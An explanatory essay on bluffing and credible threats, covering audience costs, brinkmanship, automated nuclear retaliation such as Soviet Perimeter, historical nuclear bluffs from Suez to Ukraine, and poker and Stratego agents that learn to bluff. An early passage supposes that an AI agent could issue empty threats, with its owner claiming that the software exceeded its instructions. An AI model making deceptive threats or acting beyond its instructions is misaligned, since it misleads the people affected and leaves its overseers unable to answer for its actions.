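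Scholars disagree about whether audience costs matter in practice. In survey experiments, people disapprove of leaders who make a threat and then back down. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that no crisis since 1945 shows the effect. They wrote that leaders rarely make very specific threats and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and also found no audience costs. Such costs may be hard to find in the record because leaders who fear the penalty avoid situations in which they would face it. Sawada and colleagues conclude that the evidence that audience costs exist is stronger than the evidence that they are usually large enough to bind anyone. If so, many real pledges probably fall in the range where bluffing is worthwhile.

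An AI agent has no voters to disappoint. If its owner can restart it under another name, it has no reputation to lose either, so it can break its pledges without penalty. The owner may have both, so a government might suffer for its software's empty threats as it would for a minister's. But the government could easily say that the software had exceeded its instructions, and a 2019 study of American presidents found that they could reduce the penalty for backing down by justifying the decision.

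Governments also commit themselves to a threat by putting their own people in danger. A small "tripwire" garrison in an ally's country can't stop an invasion, but its soldiers' deaths would make it hard for the government at home to stay out. Losing a few drones would create much less pressure to fight. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that a state that vastly overpowers its rival can use autonomous weapons to make credible threats without a tripwire, presumably because it would lose so little by carrying them out. Between states that can badly hurt each other, according to the paper, signals still have to involve sacrifice, and some have to put people at risk.

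### Sharing a danger

Nuclear threats are harder to make believable, because carrying one out against another nuclear power could destroy the sender. Thomas Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a party raises a risk of disaster that it does not fully control. He compared it to two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where both might slip.

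Suppose a war over the island would now be nuclear, with a loss of 100 for each side. Even a resolute defender would not start one on purpose, but it could put its forces on an alert that carries a 5% chance of starting one by accident. If the challenger then backs off, the alert is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to a resolute defender and 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100, or about −2.2, to an irresolute one. A bluffer would therefore not copy the alert unless it could stage one that looked more dangerous than it was.

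A confrontation between unmanned forces may frighten both sides less, since the first losses are only machines. AI could also add dangers that nobody chose. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that greater speed, false information and vulnerable networks leave more of a crisis to chance. Leaders also tend to overestimate both their own control over events and how centrally controlled their rivals are. A leader who does both might take more risks than intended, then mistake an accident in the rival's software for a deliberate attack. But Johnson also suggests that backing away may do less damage to a side's reputation if the danger comes from something neither side controls.

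### Handing over the decision

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. An automatic weapon might make a threat believable in the same way, by removing its owner's option to back down. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would start a war by itself if the enemy crossed a stated line. He reasoned that the more automatic the box, the less the enemy gains by testing its owner's nerve. The box would start the war even if its owner lost heart after the line was crossed.

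An automated threat works only if the rival knows that the machine is on, what will trigger it and that its owner can't quietly switch it off. Likewise, when a driver in a game of chicken throws out the steering wheel, the other driver has to see it go. A false claim of automation is a bluff, like throwing out a spare wheel and keeping the real one. It may be an easy bluff, because software that would launch a missile and software that would only ask permission can look the same from outside.

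The guard in the shipping company's network could announce that its counterattack is automatic. The intruder will still go ahead unless it puts the chance of losing its servers above 25%. If it sees a 40% chance that the automatic system exists and an independent 50% chance that the guard can reach the servers, the combined chance is only 20%, so it goes ahead. Automation removes doubt about whether the guard would carry out the threat, but not about whether the system exists or works.

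### What British voters and politicians believed

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more persuasive. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read an ambiguous threat in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia, and adds that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack.

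People then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one variant, Putin would give the order. In the other, an AI system would carry out the launch automatically, and British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was switched on.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each variant. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 and was a harder test because it dropped a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read both variants in random order.

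Making the threat explicit mattered in all three studies. In the first, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat rose from 35% after the ambiguous version to 56% after an explicit one. Support for defying it fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also backfired on Russia in some ways, since people became more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. The extra effect of automation was less consistent.

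| Automated compared with non-automated threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people think nuclear use was more likely if NATO defied the threat? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (0.56 points) |
| Were people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | No clear difference | Yes; support was about 9 points lower |
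| Did people think accidental nuclear use was more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

Schwartz and Horowitz concede that these results are somewhat inconsistent. They expected automation to make a threat more believable and so make people more willing to give in. Only the first study shows both effects. The public in the second study found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly more willing to give in. The MPs were more willing to give in, though their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was about 39% in both variants. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

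The evidence that automation adds credibility is therefore weakest among the people closest to making such decisions. In the scenario, two intelligence services also confirmed the automation, which removed the doubt that a bluff depends on. An unconfirmed claim of automation would presumably persuade fewer people, but these experiments did not test one.

### The Soviet system that nobody announced

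The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, that was close to Schelling's box. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explained to the public that the launches were a test of Perimeter. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system.

According to Blair, in a crisis the general staff would send part of the launch codes to a radio bunker, which could then act without further orders. If its instruments detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the general staff, it would put together a launch order and radio it to special rockets hundreds of miles away. These would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order, launching the missiles without any action by their crews. A small team in the bunker had to carry out some mechanical steps, and the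 rest was automatic.

Former Soviet officials contradict each other about how automatic the system was. In an interview recorded in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed sensors to trigger the launch, but that the chief of the general staff rejected the design and the trigger "was never realized". Several other officials said that the Soviet Union did deploy the trigger, to be switched on only in a crisis (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Schwartz and Horowitz describe a version in which the machine passed launch authority to an officer in the bunker, who then decided whether to launch.

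The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter the Americans. The United States, by contrast, kept aircraft in the air around the clock for a similar purpose and told Moscow about them to deter an attack, said Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who wrote about Perimeter, in an interview (KPBS, 2009). ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported that when Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, who was running the CIA when Blair's article came out, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

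*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson's two reasons for the secrecy. Soviet leaders feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had also built it "to deter themselves". A leader who trusts a machine to retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, whether or not the enemy knows about the machine.

Perimeter was a real capability that was not used as a threat, which made it the opposite of a bluff. It also shows how hard it is to check a claim that a system is automated. The designers and generals disagreed about how it was triggered even when they were free to talk, so a rival in a crisis could hardly expect to find out how it worked.

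### When machines respond faster than people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, in which human players commanded autonomous forces. Players signalled resolve by changing how much freedom their systems had, much as a government might raise its alert level. The speed of those systems then caused unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that manned forces may deter better than unmanned ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals to calm down.

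Wong gave more detail in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. But the simulated fighting killed people, and "it was a different game after that". This was an exploratory exercise in which somebody had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so it is better evidence of how people might use autonomy settings than of how fast real systems would escalate.

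*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar danger in an imagined future where leaders show toughness in negotiations by programming their red lines into drones, and one violation sets off a chain of automatic responses. Suppose one side's drones will destroy the launch site of anything that crosses a river, and the other side's will answer any strike on a launch site by bombing an airfield. Even if both sides know the threats are real, a single drone that drifts across the river in a storm would start the exchange. If either threat were a bluff, the exchange would stop when that threat had to be carried out.

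Some strategists think automation could make nuclear deterrence more stable. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need its own automatic response system, because stealthy and very fast missiles leave little time to answer a first strike. An enemy that is sure of retaliation has less reason to strike first. Other researchers think AI could improve early warning by reducing false alarms and detecting attacks sooner, which would give leaders more time to think.

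Opponents point to 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. An automatic system might have launched missiles in response. There is also very little data from nuclear wars to train such a system on. The Soviet Union had a computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it mainly information that fitted their fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare that year.

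Both arguments can be right, and which matters more depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose a crisis carries a 2% chance of a deliberate attack, and an automatic launcher would cut that to 0.5% while adding a 1% chance of a launch by mistake. The total risk would fall from 2% to about 1.5%. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 2% instead, the total would rise to about 2.5%. A government that falsely claimed to have switched the machine on, and was believed, would cut the risk of attack to 0.5% without adding any risk of a mistaken launch. A rival should doubt the claim because the government has this incentive to lie.

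In early 2023 CSIS tested how players respond when they don't know what a rival's algorithms do. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players in total, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They managed a crisis against a nuclear-armed rival whose moves the organisers had scripted. One group knew how capable the rival's AI was, and the other knew only that the rival had AI.

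In the uninformed group, 60% of the opening moves were mid-level probes of the rival's strength and resolve, compared with 36% in the informed group. The uninformed group also hit back harder after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes. Its players reasoned that a stronger blow would make up for what they didn't know. The groups did not differ clearly in their estimates of nuclear risk, or in how forcefully they responded overall at the start.

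CSIS takes the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because no group faced a rival without AI. It does suggest that a state that hides the extent of its automation, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, may face more probing in a crisis and a heavier attack once fighting starts.

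## What happened when nuclear powers bluffed?

Outsiders could not check how Perimeter worked. In the 1950s they could not check how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had either, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this.

### Missiles the Soviet Union did not have

In the autumn of 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to London and Paris demanding that they withdraw. In his letter to London, he asked where Britain would be if stronger states attacked it with modern weapons, "for instance, rocket weapons". *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) calls this threat an obvious bluff.

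When Bulganin threatened Britain with rockets, the Soviet Union had no working rocket that could reach it. A former American intelligence analyst recalls, in a document on the U.S. Department of Defense website, that the SS-3 missile lacked the range and that the SS-4, which could reach England, had not yet flown. But the Soviet Union did have bombers that could do Britain terrible harm. *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026) describes how 60 medium and 35 light bombers moved to Hungary, Poland and East Germany that August. All were types that could carry nuclear bombs, but American intelligence could not tell which planes were equipped to do so.

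Britain and France accepted a ceasefire within two days. Downes and Glaser think they very likely did so for reasons other than the letter, and most historians point to American pressure on the British pound. There is one hint that London took the letter seriously. Years later, an air force intelligence officer told the same analyst that Britain had immediately recalled two of its four squadrons on Cyprus and Crete because of it.

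Maloney summarises the usual account, in which the bluff succeeded spectacularly and set a dangerous precedent. He adds that it was riskier than it looks. At the height of the crisis, the United States sent 72 bombers on a major operation in the Arctic, at least half of them carrying nuclear weapons.

In August 1957 Khrushchev announced that he had missiles that could reach "any part of the globe", and in November 1958 Moscow claimed to be mass-producing them, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. That same month he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. The Soviet Union backed the demand by conducting more than 20 nuclear tests that autumn and stationing nuclear missiles in East Germany. The Western powers stayed, both then and when he renewed the demand in 1961.

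American forecasters, however, largely believed in the missiles. In late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500. The Soviet Union had two at the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The United States had its first one ready in September 1959. John F. Kennedy nevertheless campaigned for president in 1960 on a promise to close the "missile gap".

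A bluff that the other side believes can leave the bluffer facing a stronger rival. In the game of threats, a challenger that believes a bluff just backs off, but the United States could also build weapons. Kennedy's government sped up the land-based Minuteman and submarine-based Polaris missile programmes, and the country ended up with far more missiles than the Soviet Union had at the time. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning to build.

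It is hard to say how much of the build-up the bluff caused. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the build-up continued, so the Air Force's ambitions and Kennedy's campaign promises must have mattered too. The bluff may also have helped Khrushchev. For about four years it gave him part of the protection of a missile force at very little cost, but nobody knows whether anyone would have attacked without it.

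### After the bluff was exposed

By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown American officials how few Soviet missiles there were. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said so in public, in effect. Even after a Soviet surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. Washington also briefed its NATO allies, with pictures, expecting Soviet spies to pick up the details. Two days later the Soviet defence minister told a party congress in Moscow, "The threat does not frighten us!" (Weapons and Warfare quotes both speeches.)

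In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba. He planned to install 40, twice the number that could then reach America from Soviet soil, according to a Hudson Institute review of a history by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali. The Soviet Union had many medium-range missiles, which could hit American cities from Cuba, so putting them there would quickly give him some of the strength he had been claiming for years.

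Historians disagree about whether the exposure led to this decision. Fursenko and Naftali emphasise Berlin, where Khrushchev thought the missiles would force Kennedy to give way. "Of course, he will not want war," Khrushchev said. "He will concede." Air Force Magazine (2012) puts more weight on Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy was weak, formed after the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Khrushchev said he wanted to protect Cuba from another invasion.

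These motives fit together well enough. If Gilpatric had said nothing, the Soviet Union would have been just as short of missiles, but Khrushchev could have kept bluffing. Once he couldn't, he had to accept being weaker, spend years building missiles at home, or take the faster route of putting missiles in Cuba. Putting them in Cuba was much more dangerous than the bluff. It also depended on secrecy, and the head of the Soviet rocket forces assured him that the missiles could pass for palm trees.

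The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union closer to nuclear war than they had ever been. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### Nixon's secret alert

Khrushchev had lied about capability, but President Richard Nixon had plenty of weapons in 1969 and wanted to exaggerate his resolve. Few people would believe that a rational president would risk nuclear war to get better terms in Vietnam, so Nixon tried to seem less rational, a strategy he called the madman theory. His adviser Henry Kissinger explained in 1972 that the aim was to make the other side "think we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive's *Movement and Madman* (2023).

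Nixon wrote privately to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, threatening "measures of great consequence and force" unless there was a breakthrough by 1 November. Ho refused. American nuclear forces were on alert from 13 to 30 October. Commanders cancelled training flights, readied more bombers for takeoff and sent B-52s with nuclear weapons to circle over the polar ice. Nixon hoped the alert would frighten Moscow into putting pressure on its ally North Vietnam.

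The Soviet ambassador met Nixon halfway through the alert and brought no concession on Vietnam. When November came, Nixon did not carry out his threat, and the war went on for years. "Moscow displayed no concern", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, which suggests that Soviet leaders may not have noticed, may not have cared, or may have had less influence in Hanoi than Nixon thought.

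Downes and Glaser find two faults in the design of Nixon's alert. He wanted the Russians to see it but the American public not to, so he kept it so small that it looked like a bluff. It also had no clear link to Vietnam. The Soviet Union was then in a border conflict with China, where shooting had broken out in March, and it could have taken the alert as a warning not to attack the Chinese.

Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, was not told the purpose of the 1969 alert. State Department historians with full access to the secret files could not determine it either, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret the alert as a test of the madman theory. If they are right, the bluff failed about as safely as it could have, because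 nobody reacted. Flying the same bombers over the ice might have been much more dangerous during a crisis in which Moscow expected an attack.

The Soviet Union made a clearer threat that year. In June its bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and in August its diplomats asked other governments how they would view a Soviet strike on the real ones. China, which had been refusing to talk about the border, returned to negotiations. It is not known whether Moscow would have carried out a strike. If it was bluffing, this is one of the better examples of a nuclear bluff that calmed a conflict.

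### Iraq and its two audiences

Iraq never had a nuclear weapon, but it had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and its enemies had to guess what was left. In December 2002 it told the United Nations, in a declaration of about 12,000 pages, that it had no banned weapons. The central claim was true. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and that its nuclear programme had ended the same year.

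Few people believed Iraq's declaration, because the country had spent much of the 1990s obstructing inspectors and hiding documents. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left alone. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out.

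Saddam wanted Iran to doubt that he had given up his weapons, but that doubt also made him look guilty to Washington. When he started to cooperate in late 2002, American officials took this as a sign of guilt too. American intelligence overheard Iraqi officers discussing how to remove any mention of nerve agents from their radio instructions, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the recording to the Security Council as evidence of concealment. A later US military study of captured Iraqi records concluded that the officers had been trying to comply by removing all traces of the old programmes.

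Saddam also misjudged how much the CIA knew. The journalist Steve Coll, drawing on Saddam's own recordings, argues that Saddam thought the CIA was all-knowing and therefore already knew the weapons were gone. In Coll's account, Saddam believed that he had no secret to reveal and that the accusations were only a pretext.

Scholars disagree about how deliberate the ambiguity was. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2020 that Iraq's leaders were caught in a "cheater's dilemma", in which every honest disclosure proved that they had lied before and so invited more suspicion. Lower-level officials had their own reasons to hide things. If she is right, the wish to deter Iran explains only part of Saddam's behaviour, and Iraq might have failed to convince Washington even if he had tried earlier. It is also unclear whether the ambiguity ever deterred Iran, since there is no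 good evidence that Iran was planning to attack.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in September 1956, when the Soviet armed forces cancelled all leave. The CIA thought this was a signal to Britain and France about Suez. Maloney finds no evidence that anyone connected it with the growing unrest in Poland, where Soviet troops were moving a few weeks later.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

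When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on what he called a special regime of combat duty, though American officials saw little change in their activity. On 21 September, shortly before he annexed four Ukrainian regions, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and added that this was not a bluff. Seven weeks later Russian troops retreated from Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, and Putin used no nuclear weapon.

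American officials took the danger seriously. William Burns, the CIA director at the time, later said there had been a genuine risk that autumn. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that intelligence agencies had at one point put the chance of nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine surrounded the Russian forces near Kherson.

People who think Putin was bluffing point to the many warnings he did not carry out. Western countries sent Ukraine tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded the Russian region of Kursk, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said the idea of Russian red lines had collapsed. That November the United States let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Putin responded by revising Russia's nuclear doctrine to widen the conditions for nuclear use and by striking the city of Dnipro with a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads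 but carried none in that attack.

The argument that Russia's threats worked is based on what NATO did not do and what it did late. NATO sent no troops to fight and did not close Ukraine's airspace to Russian planes. President Joe Biden said in March 2022 that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Ukraine did not get permission to fire the long-range missiles into Russia until almost 33 months into the war.

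But Biden would have had the same reason for caution if Putin had never mentioned nuclear weapons, because everyone knew Russia had thousands of them. The arsenal probably did the most to keep NATO out of the fighting, and the threats may have mainly added delay. The delay harmed Ukraine, though people who think the risk in 2022 was real may consider it justified.

Putin also rarely said exactly what would trigger a nuclear strike, so it is hard to prove that he was bluffing. There may be a line that Ukraine and its allies never reached. If they take ten steps, each with an independent 2% chance of crossing it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, no disaster follows, and observers will be tempted to conclude that there was never a line. Ukraine and its allies would then take the eleventh step with more confidence than the evidence supports. Downes and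 Glaser regard the danger of nuclear coercion over Ukraine as significant.

### What the statistics can show

Political scientists have also looked for patterns across many crises. Most of this work is about compellence, and the two best-known studies reach opposite conclusions.

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) use a list of 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded some change and threatened force. States made some of these threats jointly, so the list gives 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

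| | Challenger with nuclear weapons | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (challengers without them) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other cases) |
| Estimated success rate, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% (challengers without them) |
| Challenger made a show of force | 78% | 74% (challengers without them) |

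Nuclear-armed states did no better than others. They may have done slightly worse, but the gap between 29% and 41% is small enough to be due to chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory or freeing hostages, and because using them would usually do the challenger more harm than the prize is worth.

Kroenig (2013) finds instead that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis. He reasons that this side would suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a higher risk of one. He studies 20 crises, all between nuclear-armed states, and splits them into 52 observations. In his later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the side with more nuclear weapons is more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

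Kroenig and his critics disagree partly about what to count. Kroenig counts a crisis whether or not anyone made a threat, because he thinks an arsenal influences a rival even if nobody mentions it. Sechser and Fuhrmann, in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), object that he counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American "victory" over the Soviet Union, although Washington demanded nothing of Moscow. Kroenig also enters each pair of states twice, once as a win and once as a loss. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability not Superiority*, also object that this inflates the number of cases.

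His treatment of allies also matters. He counts the Berlin crisis of 1961 as a Soviet win, which should be evidence against him because the United States had more weapons. But he also compares the Soviet Union with Britain and with France separately, as if neither had American protection, and so gets four observations in his favour. Sechser and Fuhrmann say the effect of nuclear superiority disappears once they account for alliances.

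Kroenig replies that their data give absurd results. In some of their calculations, states with weaker conventional forces do better at coercion, so he thinks something must be wrong with the list. They answer that the balance of forces doesn't predict the winner in his data either.

Kroenig may be wrong about the list, but success rates are a bad measure of bargaining power. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example. Suppose strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time. Their success rates are the same, but strong states get three times as much when they succeed. The risky offer in the bargaining model was an ambitious demand of this kind.

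Selection also affects which crises happen. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (Fanlo and Sukin, 2023) finds that superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. A state with a far smaller arsenal will normally give in before a crisis starts, so the ones that stand firm are those with the most to lose. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for a related problem, that nuclear powers might make demands that are harder to win, and found the reverse. Only 51% of the nuclear powers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states.

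Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have neglected selection effects. They expect the nuclear balance to matter most when a nuclear threat surprises the target, as it did Japan in 1945, because the target could not consider the balance beforehand and avoid the confrontation. They count only cases in which a state made a nuclear threat to back a demand, which in their 2024 draft left ten threats since 1945, three of them successful. Of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states that they checked in Sechser's data, 44 involved no nuclear signal.

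Three successes in ten tries are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, even if the ten were a fair sample. Scholars also disagree about which cases were successes. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Suez letters as a success because Britain and France did withdraw, but Downes and Glaser don't, because the two countries probably withdrew for other reasons. Downes and Glaser count the Soviet threat that brought China back to negotiations in 1969 as a success, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure in their main figures because there was some fighting first.

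None of these data sets records whether the state making a threat would have carried it out. They measure how often threats work, without separating bluffs from genuine threats. They also leave out any attacks that deterrence prevented. So the statistics can't show whether bluffing prevents more fights than it causes, and any answer has to come mostly from the case histories.

### Time to reconsider

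The leaders in these cases had time to think. Khrushchev's first Berlin ultimatum ran for six months. Nixon's alert lasted 18 days, and he could let it lapse without explaining himself. In October 1962 Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles in Cuba and announcing his response. On the first day most of his advisers favoured an air strike. By the end he had chosen a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to turn his ships around. That December Kennedy said he probably would not have chosen so prudently if he had needed to act within the first 24 hours. Automated forces could leave leaders far less time than that.

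## Do learning agents discover bluffing by themselves?

The bluffing rates in the game of threats come from algebra. A learning agent gets only rewards and is never told about bluffing. To test whether it bluffs anyway, researchers have mostly used games with hidden cards or pieces, because a computer can play millions of rounds and anyone can check afterwards whether a claim of strength was true.

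### Why a poker player has to bluff

Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and only she sees it. She can check, which means she shows the card at once, or bet another chip. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding another chip, and then Ann shows the card. If she shows a high card she wins the pot, and otherwise Bob does.

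If Ann bets only with high cards, her bets reveal her hand, and Bob will learn to fold whenever she bets. She then wins one chip with a high card, loses one with a low card and breaks even.

Suppose she also bets with a third of her low cards. Three of every four bets are now honest and one is a bluff. Bob loses one chip each time he folds. If he calls all four, he loses two chips three times and wins two chips once, which also averages one chip lost per bet. Ann now gains a third of a chip per hand whatever he does.

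Bob's best reply is to call two-thirds of her bets. Her bluffs then fail twice as often as they work, but on average she loses no more by bluffing than the one chip a low card would have lost anyway. Her profit comes from her high cards, because Bob now has to call some of her bets in case she is bluffing.

### How regret minimisation arrives at a bluff

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, is the standard algorithm for computer poker. The program plays both sides. After each round, it calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the player's current mix of actions. It adds this difference, called the action's regret, to a running total for that action. In the next round, it picks among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

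Suppose Ann starts by bluffing with half her low cards, and Bob starts by calling half her bets. A bluff then loses 0.5 chips on average and a check loses 1, so her current mix loses 0.75. The regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking. Bob also does better by calling than by folding, since a third of the bets he sees are bluffs.

In the second round Ann therefore always bluffs and Bob always calls. Each bluff loses one chip more than a check would have, so her total for checking rises to 0.75 while her total for bluffing stays at 0.25. In the third round she bluffs a quarter of the time, and in the fourth not at all. Bob keeps calling and losing to high cards until his total for folding turns positive. By the seventh round he folds to four bets out of five, and by the tenth Ann bluffs with about two-thirds of her low cards.

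The strategies keep swinging back and forth, but their averages over all rounds converge to the equilibrium, where Ann bluffs with a third of her low cards and Bob calls two-thirds of her bets. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Each learner's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero. When two such learners play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

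CFR has no rule about deception. In larger games, it keeps a separate tally of regrets for each decision point. It weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point, assuming the player tries to get there. The "counterfactual" in the name refers to this assumption.

### A learner that only estimates values

A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate, from games it has played, how much reward will follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If it held a low card and Bob called half the time, it would learn that a bluff loses 0.5 on average and a check loses 1, so it would bluff every time. If Bob called three-quarters of the time, a bluff would lose 1.25, so it would never bluff. It cannot deliberately bluff one time in three, because it acts at random only when exploring.

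*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) compares bluffing by a DQN agent and a CFR agent. In Leduc hold'em, each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. A pair beats any unpaired card. The study used a full 52-card deck. The agents trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000 that were recorded.

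The study defined a bluff in two ways. The simpler rule counted any raise with an unpaired card below ten. The stricter rule counted a raise if the hand was clearly weaker than the hands players usually raised with in that situation. Under either rule, a bluff succeeded if the opponent folded immediately.

Both agents bluffed, and CFR bluffed more often under both rules. Under the simpler rule, 36% of CFR's bluffs and 34% of DQN's succeeded. Under the stricter rule, the rates were 37% for CFR and 39% for DQN. Začiragić and colleagues suggest that DQN bluffs less because it does so only when it estimates that it will gain from the bluff, whereas CFR has to stay unpredictable. They take the similar success rates as a sign that bluffing results more from the game than from the algorithm.

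The simpler rule probably counts too many raises as bluffs. A nine beats a random card more often than it loses, so raising with one is hardly a bluff, yet most of the bluffs the rule counted for CFR were with sevens, eights and nines. The training was also too short for CFR to reach equilibrium, so its bluffing rates might have changed with more training. But DQN bluffed most often with weak cards, from three to six. It had no concept of an opponent's beliefs, and learned to raise with these cards because raising sometimes made the other side fold.

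### Stratego pieces that pose as others

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn an opposing piece's strength only when it meets one of their own. DeepMind's agent DeepNash learned the game in 2022 through self-play, or training against copies of itself. In such games, ordinary self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies, much as Ann and Bob did. To prevent this, DeepNash's training penalised the agent for straying from a reference strategy. Once the agent's strategy settled, it became the new reference, and the process was repeated. On an online platform, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players.

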